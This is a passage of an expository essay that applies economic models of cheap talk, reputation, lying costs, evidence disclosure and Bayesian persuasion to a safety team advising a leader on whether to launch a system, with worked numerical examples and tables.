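The direction of the distortion depends on which type of person the leader distrusts. If she worries about people who would approve anything, an honest tester may hesitate to say "safe." Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, also find that unbiased experts sometimes deliberately take the politically incorrect position for the sake of their reputations.

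In economic models, telling the leader about people's biases doesn't always help. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) cites earlier work showing that mandatory disclosure need not improve communication. The paper itself models an auditor who can verify experts' conflicts of interest and choose what to reveal about them.

### Disagreeing to look able

The testers described so far don't know how good they are. A person who does know may disagree with the boss to show it. No-men arise for this reason in Kim and Ryu's model, in which only the person himself knows how accurate his information is.

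Suppose again that the prior probability of danger is 20%, that each tester knows whether he is an expert or a guesser, and that the truth always comes out. A guesser knows that his test is worthless, so he says "safe" and is right 80% of the time. Only experts warn. A warning that comes true therefore proves that the tester is an expert, while after a correct "safe" the leader still puts the chance that he is one at 50%. A guesser who bluffed by saying "dangerous" would expect a reputation of 0.2, compared with 0.4 for saying "safe." The leader can therefore trust every warning, even though testers who were unsure of their own ability kept quiet at the same prior.

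Bluffing becomes worthwhile if the prior probability of danger is above one third, or if warnings stop launches, so that no one can expose a bluff. In the second case, with the prior still at 20%, guessers raise the alarm 24% of the time regardless of the facts. A leader who hears a warning should then put the probability of danger at 56% instead of 100%. Lukyanov and Vlasova describe a 2023 model by Camara and Dupuis in which an expert can likewise avoid being judged by recommending inaction.

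Economists use the terms anti-herding and anti-pandering for this tendency to move away from the expected answer. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) names Gilat Levy's 2004 work and a 1996 paper by Prendergast and Lars Stole as models that produce it.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's examples, experts who know their own ability exaggerate if the listener expects to hear their overall conclusion, because abler people tend to reach more extreme conclusions. If she expects the raw test result instead, they still shade it toward the expected answer, although abler experts do so less.

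Conformity is therefore more likely when people are unsure of their own ability and everyone starts out strongly favoring the same answer. Disagreement is more likely when people know how good their information is and the listener treats boldness as a sign of confidence. Learning the truth sooner makes unsure testers more willing to warn and bluffers less willing to.

### Competing for one promotion

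*Yes-Men in Tournaments* (Cummins and Nyman, 2013) studies yes-men in tournaments, where workers compete for a fixed prize, such as a promotion. This competition could encourage conformity. Suppose two testers who don't know their own ability examine the same system, the prior probability of danger is 20%, and the leader never learns whether the system is dangerous. If one says "safe" and the other says "dangerous," the leader should think there is a 53% chance that the first is an expert and a 13% chance that the second is, so a tester who says "safe" can only win or tie.

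If the truth does come out, the promotion goes to whoever was right, with a coin toss to settle ties. A tester whose result indicates danger then has a 41% chance of beating an honest rival if he says "safe" and a 34% chance if he warns. He would warn only if the prior probability of danger were at least 25%, the same threshold as without a rival. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove a similar result for experts with independent signals who care about their relative reputations. Under standard assumptions, each behaves as if he were alone.

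Hörner and Onuchic show that competition between speakers can restore honesty if the judge chooses in the right way when both claims are plausible. In their model, one speaker knows the truth and the other, a quack, knows nothing. The judge has some rough information and must choose one of them. If only one speaker's claim fits her information, she picks that speaker. If both fit, she can't tell who the quack is, and how she chooses affects what the speakers say.

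If the boss chose at random, the quack would be tempted to pander by making moderate claims, which are more likely to fit the boss's information, and the honest equilibrium would fail. If the boss instead favors the more extreme claim by the right amount, moderate claims lose their advantage. The expert then tells the truth, and the quack makes each claim as often as an expert would. When some answers are more likely than others from the start, the quack avoids the most extreme claims, but the expert still tells the truth.

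This result reverses the usual conclusion about reputation and honesty, but it assumes that the judge has some information to check the two speakers against and knows that one of them is better informed. A leader who hears from only one safety team has no second speaker to compare it with.

### Seeing the choice but not the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, shows that watching subordinates more closely to fix these problems can backfire, depending on whether the superior sees what a person did or how it turned out.

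In Prat's example, two options, A and B, are equally likely to be right, and half of all agents are able. An able agent's signal always points to A when A is right, but it is a coin flip when B is right. A less able agent's signal is always a coin flip. The probability that an agent is able is therefore 3/5 if his signal points to A and 1/3 if it points to B.

Suppose the superior sees both the choice and the result, and expects agents to follow their signals. When A is right, an agent who chose A has a 2/3 chance of being able, and one who chose B has no chance. When B is right, the chance is 1/2 for either choice. Choosing A never makes an agent look worse and sometimes makes him look better, so every agent chooses A and is right half the time. If the superior sees only whether the choice succeeded, an agent looks best by succeeding, so he follows his signal and is right 5/8 of the time.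 The superior also learns something about his ability, which she can't do when everyone chooses A.

If one signal suggests only slightly higher ability than the other, the agent still follows his signal, and the superior learns more by watching his choice. When watching is harmful, she has to commit in advance not to watch, because once the agent has chosen, she always gains from knowing what he did.

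Prat also considers cases where the superior only sometimes sees the result of the agent's choice. An agent who makes the fashionable choice against his own evidence worries mainly that she will see it fail. The less likely she is to see the result, the stronger the case for hiding the choice from her. Prat connects this with open-government laws, which more than 30 countries had adopted. All of them allowed some short-term secrecy while officials were still making a decision.

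He also cites a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues suggesting that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors monitored the pension funds closely. Mutual fund investors looked mostly at yearly returns, while pension fund investors also asked managers to explain their strategies. This fits the theory, but the two kinds of funds also differ in other ways.

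Keeping choices secret suits a fund manager, who makes the decision himself, but it is harder with a tester, whose report the leader has to read to use. The leader can still try to make results easier to see, but there may be no result if she stops the launch.

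## Warnings that are discounted because the two sides want different things

The testers in the last section worried about what the leader thought of them. Even if the team's pay, standing and future jobs don't depend on what it writes, the leader may still learn little from its reports, because the team wants a different decision than she does, and here the reports err toward alarm.

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) gave the standard account of cheap talk between people whose interests partly align. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of a few ranges the truth lies in. The closer the two sides' preferences are, the better the receiver does, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium.

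### Why exact reports fail and rough categories survive

Suppose the leader has already decided to launch and is choosing a level of caution from 0 (release to everyone tomorrow) to 1 (a long trial with a handful of users). As before, only the team knows the risk r, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The leader wants the level of caution to equal r, while the team wants r + 0.1. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the caution it wants and the caution it gets.

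If the leader believed exact numbers, a team that found a risk of 0.3 would report 0.4, because it wants her to be as cautious as she would be with a risk of 0.4. Once she learned to subtract 0.1, the team would report 0.5. Each correction leads to a larger exaggeration, so she can't rely on exact reports.

Now suppose the team can say only "low" or "high", and uses "low" for risks up to 0.3. The leader sets caution equal to the average risk behind each word, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A team that finds a risk of 0.25 wants caution of 0.35. Saying "low" gets it 0.2 too little and saying "high" gets it 0.3 too much, so it truthfully says "low". At a risk of 0.35 it wants 0.45, which is closer to what "high" gets it, so it is truthful again. The team would like to exaggerate slightly, but calling a low risk "high" would raise the leader's caution by more than it wants.

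The dividing line has to be 0.3. A team exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two words, so the caution it wants must lie halfway between the leader's two responses. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, the cheap-talk lecture of an MIT course, derives the general rule for neighboring boundaries:

aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b,

where b is the preference gap and the a's are the boundaries between categories, starting at 0 and ending at 1. With two categories and a gap of 0.1, this becomes 1 = 2a₁ + 0.4, so a₁ is 0.3. Three categories are impossible, because the lowest would need a negative width.

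The rule also makes each category 4b wider than the one below it. Here "low" covers 0.3 of the scale and "high" covers 0.7, so a cautious team's warnings are vaguer than its reassurances.

The leader's average loss is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if she heard nothing and applied caution of 0.5 every time. The table gives the most informative equilibrium for other gaps.

| Preference gap | Categories | Boundaries between them | Leader's average loss |
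|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

At a gap of 0.25, the lower category shrinks to nothing. A team that found no risk at all would still want caution of 0.25, so a response of 0.5 would suit it as well as a response of zero. At any larger gap, it would strictly prefer to say "high". Every team then says "high", so the word conveys no information and only babbling remains.

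The team loses from this too. With a gap of 0.1, its average loss is 0.041, but the loss would be 0.01 if its reports were exact and believed. Like Sally with her employer, the team would gladly promise to be honest before it knew the risk, but would want to break the promise afterwards.

Since babbling is always possible, the table shows only what the two sides can achieve if they coordinate. Crawford and Sobel argued informally that people would settle on the most informative equilibrium, and Wolitzky notes that Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Sobel later gave this some formal support. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, without changing the theorem.

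The result depends more on how simple the setting is. In this example, a leader who knew r would know exactly what to do. Aybas and Callander (2023), in *Efficient Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study decisions with many possible actions and much that is unknown. They find an equilibrium in which the expert gets exactly the action she would choose with full authority. When a leader can't work out how to correct biased advice, the adviser may have much more influence than the table shows.

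### When the leader can only launch or stop

In the running example, the leader can only launch or stop, and the team wants to stop when the risk is above 0.2. If the team warns whenever it wants to stop, its warnings cover risks from 0.2 to 1. The average risk is then 0.6 after a warning and 0.1 after an all-clear.

A leader with a threshold of 0.5 therefore acts on every warning, and one with a threshold of 0.7 ignores them all. The switch comes at a threshold of 0.6, where the gap is 0.4.

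| Leader's threshold | Response to a warning | Share of systems she stops | Share on which she would decide differently if she saw r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always stops | 80% | 30% |
| 0.59 | Always stops | 80% | 39% |
| 0.61 | Always launches | 0% | 39% |
| 0.7 | Always launches | 0% | 30% |

The leader at 0.59 does whatever the team wants and stops many systems that she would have launched if she had seen the test results. The leader at 0.61 has almost the same preferences but launches everything, including the 39% of systems that she and the team would both have stopped.

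A stronger word for the worst cases doesn't help. If the team tried to reserve "severe" for risks above 0.7, so that a leader with that threshold would listen, it would also say "severe" when it found a risk of 0.45, because it wants to stop that launch too. Soon it would use the word for every risk above 0.2, and the average risk behind a "severe" warning would fall back to 0.6. Using numbers doesn't help either, because if the team writes 0.9 whenever it wants to stop a launch, the leader can infer only that the risk averages 0.6.

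Garfagnini and colleagues prove a matching result for the opposite case, in which the adviser is too keen to accept projects and the superior would otherwise reject them. The superior always follows the adviser's recommendation up to a critical level of bias, and always ignores it beyond that level. They also show that extra messages add nothing when there are only two possible decisions. Whenever the adviser is persuasive, the outcome is the same as if he had made the decision himself.

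Their result also shows that advice always gets through if the superior already leans the same way as the adviser, which suits cautious teams. A leader with a threshold of 0.4 would stop by default, and she has every reason to believe a team more cautious than she is when it says that a system is safe. The same team could spend years giving all-clears that one leader trusts completely and then find that her successor, who launches by default, ignores its warnings.

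The switch is this sharp only when the leader has no evidence of her own. Garfagnini and colleagues also model a superior who has some. She follows the adviser only when her own evidence is middling, and decides alone when it is very strong either way. In a real company, attention to warnings would therefore probably fade gradually as the two sides' goals diverge, instead of vanishing at a single point.

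Unlike Prendergast's yes-man, the team in these examples has a stake in the decision. It exaggerates the danger rather than flattering the leader, so she discounts what it says. Telling the team that she welcomes bad news wouldn't help, because it already gives her too much bad news for her to use.

### What happens when lying has a price

Cheap-talk models explain why a leader would discount a warning, but not why warnings sound alarming. If only the categories matter, the team could call them "green" and "blue" just as well as "low" and "high". *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) explains inflated language by assuming that misreporting is costly. The cost may be a penalty if an audit catches the lie, the work of falsifying figures, or a plain dislike of lying.

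Return to the leader who chooses a level of caution, with a gap of 0.1. Suppose that misreporting costs the team a quarter of the squared distance between its number and the truth. Kartik's solution for this kind of case has the leader read a reported number m, up to a limit, as a risk of

m − 0.4 × (1 − e^(−2.5m)),

where 0.4 is the gap divided by the lying cost (0.1/0.25) and 2.5 is its inverse. The team reports as follows.

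| True risk | Number the team reports | Risk the leader infers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 0.62 or more | 1 | 0.81 |

The leader expects the team to exaggerate and corrects for it. She can work out the true risk from any report below the top number, so exaggerating gains the team nothing. The team exaggerates anyway, because she would also discount an honest report, reading 0.3 as a risk of 0.09.

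The team can't report a risk above 1, so it gives the same report for all risks from 0.62 upward, and the leader can't tell a bad system from a disastrous one. Kartik proves that this pooling survives however large the penalty for lying is, although a larger penalty narrows the range of risks that are pooled.

Even so, the leader is much better informed than with pure cheap talk, and her average loss falls from 0.031 to about 0.0045. The team's loss also falls, from 0.041 to 0.033, though more than half of what remains comes from exaggerations that fool nobody. At this lying cost, some information gets through until the gap between what the two sides want reaches 0.5, twice the limit for cheap talk.

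If the leader becomes keener to launch, so that the gap doubles to 0.2, a team that finds a risk of 0.3 will report 0.81 instead of 0.61. Yes-men would report lower risks to her. If the systems under test stay equally risky, a change of leader could therefore in principle show which problem a company has.

Kartik shows that trusting listeners create the same incentives as a cost of lying. Suppose the team thinks there is a 20% chance that the leader will take its number at face value. If she did, a wild exaggeration would make her more cautious than even the team wants, and this risk restrains the team. In the formulas, a 20% chance works like a lying cost of a quarter, except that the report with the lowest cost is the truth plus 0.1, since that is what the team would like a trusting leader to believe. A trusting leader does badly because she accepts numbers that the team has inflated for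 a skeptical one.

He gives the example of stock analysts at brokerage firms, who tend to inflate their recommendations when the firm also has an underwriting relationship with the company whose stock they rate. They face pressure to get clients to buy, but accuracy earns them pay and reputation, and losing these is their cost of lying.

In many organizations, the reader of a report can't see the standard for an honest one, such as the internal checklist behind an auditor's rating or the accounting estimate behind a manager's figure. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu 2026) models senders who incur a cost when their reports depart from this private standard. Even small costs can bring communication close to full revelation, but only through more and more inflated reports, and the sender may end up worse off than if the reports had revealed nothing. When the two sides nearly agree, all parties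 prefer cheap talk alone to a system that adds such reports. By this reasoning, formal risk scores are most useful between people who disagree moderately, and close allies may do better to talk.

### Earning belief over several launches

The team facing a leader with a threshold of 0.7 would do better to warn only above a risk of 0.5. The average risk behind a warning would then be 0.75, and she would obey. The team would have to accept some launches it dislikes, but it would stop the riskiest half of all systems instead of none. This policy is hard to keep to because the team will still want to warn when it finds a risk of 0.45.

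A team that expects to report again has a reason not to distort its reports. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, though promises alone are not enough. Sobel sees this as a justification for long-term arrangements without binding contracts. He also describes when people benefit from exploiting a good reputation.

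A simple example, not taken from Sobel's models, shows how a team might gain and use up credibility. The leader's threshold is still 0.7, but she no longer knows the team's. She thinks it is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.2, and she expects either kind of team to warn whenever it wants to stop. When the team gives a first warning, the average risk is therefore 0.67, just too low to make her stop.

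Suppose the first report is an all-clear instead. Teams that share her threshold give all-clears 70% of the time and cautious teams only 20%, so she now puts the chance that this team shares her threshold at 78%. If its second report is a warning, the average risk behind it is 0.74, so she stops the launch.

The warning also makes her less confident that the team shares her view, because cautious teams warn more often. Her confidence drops to 57%, below the 64% she needs to obey another warning. Because the launch never happened, she can't check whether the risk was 0.9 or 0.3. The team has to give at least one more all-clear before she will listen again, even if the next system is the most dangerous one yet.

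A cautious team that anticipates all this may pass a system it would rather stop, like the tester who feared looking disloyal. If the leader suspects this, each all-clear adds less to the leader's trust in the team, so the team takes longer to build credibility.

### A leader who does her own testing

*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2010) shows that a leader who responds to exaggerated reports by gathering information herself can end up worse off.

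In her example, the truth is 0, ½ or 1 (nil, medium or high risk), each equally likely. The decision-maker wants an action equal to the truth, and the expert wants it to be ⅓ higher. When the decision-maker has no evidence of her own, the best they can do is have the expert say only whether the truth is 0. If it is, he would like an action of ⅓. An honest report gets him 0 and a false alarm gets him ¾, which is further from ⅓, so he tells the truth. Her average loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

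Exaggeration becomes safer for the expert if she has her own test that is right 70% of the time and never mistakes one extreme for the other, because the test limits how far she overreacts. If the truth is zero and he raises a false alarm, her test will probably indicate zero, so she rules out the highest value and chooses ½. Otherwise, the test indicates ½ and she chooses 0.65. Both choices are closer to the ⅓ he wants than the ¾ she would choose after a false alarm without the test, and ½ is also closer than zero.

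He therefore raises the alarm whatever he finds, so she learns nothing from him and has only her test to rely on. Her average loss rises to 6/85, or about 0.071. She can't ignore the test, because once she has the result, it is always sensible to use it.

But an expert who dislikes risk has some reason to be more precise, because he doesn't know how the decision-maker's evidence will combine with his message. In the cases Moreno de Barreda works out in full, the temptation to exaggerate is stronger, and reports get vaguer as the decision-maker's evidence improves. Whether the decision-maker loses overall depends on the kind of evidence. In a model by Ernest Lai that Moreno de Barreda cites, the decision-maker knows only whether the truth lies above or below some point. The expert again tells her less, but she always gains on balance.

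### Recommending what the leader will accept

A leader who doesn't trust a subordinate about how large a risk is may still believe the subordinate about which of two risks is larger. Wolitzky illustrates this with a result by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh. A seller wants to sell one of two goods and doesn't care which. The buyer would ignore any claim that a good is excellent, but she can believe the seller about which is better, because the seller gains nothing by lying about it. In the example, the comparison raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds, and both sides benefit.

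This works because the two goods look alike before the seller speaks. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies the case where the options already look different. An adviser and a decision-maker agree about which of several projects is best. They disagree only about choosing none of them, which has value for the decision-maker but not for the adviser. The adviser may then recommend a project that he knows is worse than another because the decision-maker is more likely to accept it.

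Their numerical example fits a launch well. Suppose the leader's outside option is to launch as planned. The team wants her to do one of two other things:

- **Launch with mitigations**, such as filters or usage limits. These either work, in which case the option is worth 7 to both sides, or hardly work, in which case it is worth 1.
- **Delay the launch** to fix the underlying problem, which is worth either 4 or 6 to both sides.

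All four combinations are equally likely, and only the team knows which is true. An honest team would recommend mitigations when they work and a delay when they don't. The leader would then value mitigations at 7 if the team recommended them, and a delay at 5 on average if the team recommended that. Before the team speaks, delay looks better, with an average value of 5 against 4. Che and colleagues call mitigations "conditionally better-looking" because they are the more valuable option when each is judged by its value if recommended.

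If launching as planned is worth less than 5 to the leader, she accepts either recommendation and the team is honest. If it is worth 5.2, she would overrule an honest team whenever it recommended a delay, and the team would get a payoff of 0. The team does better by recommending mitigations that hardly work, which gives it a payoff of 1.

In equilibrium, when mitigations hardly work and a delay is worth 4, the team gives way and recommends mitigations in only one case out of three. If a delay is worth 6 instead, it recommends the delay. A recommended delay is therefore worth 5.2 on average, slightly more than before, and the leader accepts one in four. She accepts every recommendation of mitigations, although one in seven is for mitigations that hardly work.

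In those cases, the team and the leader would both have preferred a delay to the option they chose. The leader's average payoff is 5.75, but it would be 6 if launching as planned were worth less than 5 to her. Having an attractive alternative makes her worse off because it changes what the team is willing to tell her. The distortion grows as the value of launching as planned rises to 5.5. Above that, she ignores every recommendation and launches without mitigations.

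Pandering makes a report look more like a yes-man's, even though it comes from a difference in preferences. The team recommends the milder remedy instead of exaggerating the danger, so a leader's record of accepting every recommended mitigation is poor evidence that her team tells her what it thinks. Che and colleagues distinguish pandering from Prendergast's theory and from career concerns, because the adviser in their model cares only about the decision at hand.

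The leader can't easily solve this by promising to be open-minded. Che and colleagues also examine a decision-maker who can commit in advance to how she will respond to each recommendation. If the adviser would pander without such a commitment, then under fairly mild conditions her best rule reduces the pandering without eliminating it.

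## Hiding evidence, not looking for it, and choosing tests that will pass

The team that pandered to its leader could recommend whatever it liked because she couldn't check. With hard evidence, such as test results, a team can only choose what to show. Kartik places cheap talk and hard evidence at opposite ends of a scale of how much a team loses by lying. When the two sides want very different things, the leader learns nothing from cheap talk but can learn everything from hard evidence.

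### Why silence gives a team away

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the reason, now called unraveling, in 1981. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Smith, illustrates it with students who can show or hide their grades. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and only students above 3.8 show theirs. Employers will assume that a student who stays silent has an average of about 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by showing theirs too. Employers then assume that a silent student has about a 2.45, so the students above 2.45 also show their grades, and so on. In the end, only a student with a 2.0 has nothing to gain by showing their grades.

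Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves that a salesman reveals everything he knows about his product that matters to the purchase, because the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be.

If this worked inside firms, leaders would never need to worry about missing results. It requires all of the following:

- The leader knows that the evidence exists.
- The team can show it at no cost.
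- She has time to take all of it in.
- She knows which decision the team wants.
- She draws the worst conclusion from silence and acts on it.

Showing evidence often means writing it up, which takes time, and a written record of a defect may turn up in a lawsuit. Suppose that a product's safety is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that a product team wants the leader's estimate of it to be as high as possible. If showing a result is as bad for the team as a drop of 0.1 in her estimate, Smith's equation for this case implies that the team hides every result below 0.2.

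Leaders also have limited time, and Milgrom shows that when a buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman presents the most favorable ones. Suppose a product has ten parts, each with a safety score between 0 and 1, and the leader has time to look at two. The team shows her scores of 0.91 and 0.82. If she knows there are ten, she can infer that the other eight are below 0.82 and average about 0.41, so the average for the whole product is about 0.50. She isn't misled about the average, but she doesn't know which parts are weak. If she thinks there were only two tests, she estimates the average at 0.865.

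Silence is also hard to interpret if she doesn't know what the team wants. If she thinks the team is equally likely to favor launching or stopping, silence leaves her estimate at 0.5. A team that wants to launch then hides every result below 0.5, and a team that wants to stop hides every result above it. Half of all results stay hidden, even though she knows they exist.

A biased leader may not draw the worst conclusion. Milgrom's buyer has to form a sensible belief about every report and act on it, but a leader who has already announced a launch date may find it convenient to take "no problems reported" at face value.

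### When the team may have nothing to show

The premise that fails most easily is that the leader knows the evidence exists. Milgrom's argument assumes that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know." *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information that would move their firm's share price without affecting its future earnings. Later work built on one of its explanations, which is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none can't prove it.

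Suppose the product team has a test result with probability 0.6. The leader knows this probability but not whether the team has a result this time. If it stays silent, it may be hiding something bad or it may have nothing. The team will show a result only if the result is better than what she would assume from silence, so the cutoff T has to equal her estimate after silence:

T = (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × T × T/2) / (0.4 + 0.6 × T).

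The first term in the numerator covers teams with no result, whose products have an average safety of 0.5. The second covers teams that hold a result below T, whose products average T/2. Solving for T gives a cutoff of about 0.39. If the probability that a team has a result is 0.9 instead of 0.6, the cutoff falls to about 0.24.

| Chance that the team has a result | It hides results below | Chance that silence conceals a result |
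|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.46 | 16% |
| 60% | 0.39 | 37% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 100% | 0 | (no silence) |

Suppose the leader launches whenever she thinks the product is more than 30% likely to be safe. If the team has a 60% chance of getting a test result, she launches when it reports nothing, so a team with a disastrous result can get its product out by staying silent. If the chance is 90%, she doesn't launch when the team reports nothing.

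Letting teams hide results doesn't raise the leader's average estimate of their products, which stays at 0.5, as it would if she saw every result. A team that hides a bad result gains at the expense of a team that really has no result, whose product she rates at 0.39 instead of 0.5. Honest teams therefore have a reason to want a testing schedule that everyone can see.

The schedule works only if the leader knows about it. If the team starts testing 90% of its products while she still believes the figure is 60%, the cutoff stays at 0.39, and the team hides a result in 35% of all cases, up from 23%. A company that wants bad results reported should therefore have someone outside the team set the date of each test and tell the leader once it has run.

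These models probably exaggerate how much people hide. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that the models can't account for how often managers forecast bad news. Managers may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they say nothing, and the basic models leave out both motives. Smith also doubts that Dye's explanation suits earnings forecasts, because investors know that a firm must have some information about its own earnings. Dye's explanation fits drug trials better, since outsiders don't know when the results will arrive.

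### Why search if the boss will overrule you?

So far the team has come across its evidence by chance. In practice, somebody has to choose to spend time running a test. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority overrules her subordinate when she knows enough to have her own favorite option. When she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because picking something herself could turn out much worse.

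The subordinate's research therefore benefits him only when the boss is uninformed. Suppose getting his preferred project gives him a utility of 1, and finding it with probability e reduces his utility by e²/2. If the boss becomes informed with probability E, his best choice is e = 1 − E. He finds his project 90% of the time if she is informed 10% of the time, but only 70% if she is informed 30% of the time.

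This can leave her worse off when she knows more. Suppose her favorite project is worth 1 to her and his is worth 0.7 on average. Her average payoff falls from 0.667 when she is informed 10% of the time to 0.643 when she is informed 30% of the time, even before counting the time she spent. Aghion and Tirole list several things that protect a subordinate's initiative, including an overworked boss, urgent decisions, and a boss with a reputation for not interfering in minor matters.

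Their boss overrules people because she has learned something. A leader committed to a launch may overrule people without learning anything, which gives a safety team even less reason to search. Hard evidence might still change her mind if it showed a risk above her threshold. If the risk is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, a test has a 30% chance of showing such a risk when her threshold is 0.7 and a 5% chance when it is 0.95. A team that would spend a month on the test at the lower threshold may reasonably skip it at the higher one.

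### Advisers who tell everything they know

In *Communication with endogenous information acquisition*, Pei (2015) studies cheap talk from an adviser who pays for her information and chooses how much detail to gather. She ends up telling the decision-maker everything she knows, because if she planned to send the same message after two different findings, she could have saved money by not telling them apart.

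The team in the earlier example wanted 0.1 more caution than its leader and could credibly say only "low" or "high." When it already knew the exact risk, it withheld most of what it knew. If it has to pay for research, it learns only whether the risk is above or below a cutoff, and it reports that truthfully. A leader who demanded to see its files would learn nothing more.

The line's position depends on the cost of research, which Pei assumes is proportional to the findings' value to a decision-maker. When research is nearly free, the line is close to 0.3, as in ordinary cheap talk. If research costs a quarter of its value to the leader, the line drops to 0.23, so "high" becomes even vaguer. If it costs 1.8 times its value, there is an equilibrium with the line at 0.75, and the team's warnings become more precise than its reassurances. This reverses the usual pattern. With a gap of 0.1,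 however, the reversal requires research to cost the team more than 1.4 times what the leader would gain from it, which is probably rare.

Pei's result holds only if the decision-maker can't see what the adviser chose to investigate. If she can see the research plan, she may respond differently to an adviser who skimped on research. The adviser may then do more research than he intends to share, and so go back to withholding findings.

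A rule against withholding can also discourage research. Suppose a company requires its product team to report every result it holds but doesn't require it to run any tests. If the team reports nothing, the leader concludes that nobody tested the product. She then estimates its safety at 0.5 and launches it if she needs only 0.3. Running the test would create a 30% chance of a result that stops the launch, so a team that wants to launch is better off not testing, which the rule allows.

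### How to win approval with an honest test

Requiring a test doesn't solve the problem if the team can choose which one. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who must report the full outcome of his investigation to a judge but chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order. The numbers in that example also work for a product manager who wants an approver to accept a product.

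Suppose 30% of products are safe, and the approver accepts a product only if she is at least 50% sure that it is safe. Without a test, she rejects everything. With a perfect test, she accepts the 30% that are safe. The manager can do better with a test that passes every safe product and also 3/7 of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 products, the results are:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
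| Pass | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Fail | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Half of the products that pass are safe. That is just enough for the approver to accept every product that passes, which is 60% of the total. She knows exactly how the test works and why the manager chose it, and nobody has hidden a result or made a false statement.

The manager can't make the test any more lenient, because the approver would then be less than 50% sure that a product that passed was safe, and would reject everything. He also doesn't want to fail any safe products, because each one he passes lets him pass an unsafe one as well. So a product that fails is certainly unsafe, and one that passes has a 50% chance of being safe, which is the minimum the approver will accept.

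The test doesn't help the approver. She would be right about 70 of the 100 products if she rejected them all without testing. With the test, she accepts the 30 safe products and 30 unsafe ones and rejects the other 40, so she is still right about 70. A perfect test would have made her right about all 100. Lauwers and Van Cayseele point out in *Who is afraid of Bayesian persuasion?* that the harm falls on people who don't appear in the model, such as innocent defendants whom the judge convicts. Here, it would fall on the users of the 30 unsafe products she accepts.

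A stricter approver gets a better test. The highest approval rate the manager can reach is the share of safe products divided by the confidence she requires. He can get 40% of products approved if she requires 75% confidence, and 33% if she requires 90%. Announcing a strict standard in advance would help her, but after a pass she would be tempted to go back to 50%.

The model assumes that the manager commits to the test before he knows the result and can't change the result afterwards. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* relaxes the second assumption by sometimes letting a leader replace an official report with any message the leader chooses. Suppose the product manager can turn a fail into a pass 10% of the time. For the approver to still accept products reported as passing, the official test could pass at most 37% of unsafe products, instead of 43%. If he could turn a fail into a pass more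 than 3/7 of the time, even a perfect test would not persuade her.

In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara describe choosing an experiment as one way people lobby decision-makers inside organizations. Choosing the experiment is useful only to someone who needs to change the decision the leader would make by default. If a leader already plans to launch a product, a product manager who agrees with her needs no test, but a safety team that opposes the launch might benefit from designing one.

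In the earlier launch example, a leader with a threshold of 0.7 ignored every warning from a team that wanted to stop whenever the risk was above 0.2. Suppose the team instead commits to a test that fails every system with a risk above 0.4 and reports only pass or fail. Systems that fail have an average risk of 0.7, which just meets her threshold, so she stops 60% of launches instead of none. The team could give a verbal warning about a system with a risk of 0.3, but the test would pass it. The leader gains nothing from a line at 0.4, because a fail leaves her indifferent between stopping and launching. A line at 0.5 would benefit both sides, and the test would commit the team to a policy it couldn't keep to with warnings alone.

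### What an auditor could find

Suppose an outside auditor can read the team's reports and its log of every test. She would need different kinds of evidence to detect whether the team withheld results, avoided looking for them, or chose an easy test.

| What the team did | What the auditor sees | What the auditor needs to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld results | Results in the log that are missing from the report | A log that the team can't edit |
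| Avoided looking | A report that matches a short log | A separate list of the tests a careful team would have run |
| Chose an easy test | A report that matches a full log, with the test run on schedule | Products already known to be unsafe, to see how many the test passes |

Withholding is the easiest of the three to prove, because the auditor only has to compare two documents. An auditor who can confirm that the log is complete also supplies the missing premise of the unraveling argument. The leader doesn't have to read the log herself, as long as she knows that someone would notice a gap.

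If the team avoided running a test, the auditor has to argue about why it never happened. The team can say that it had no budget or that the test seemed unnecessary, and either may be true. An email canceling the test after a worrying early reading would be much stronger evidence of avoidance, but a team that expected bad news from the start may never have scheduled the test.

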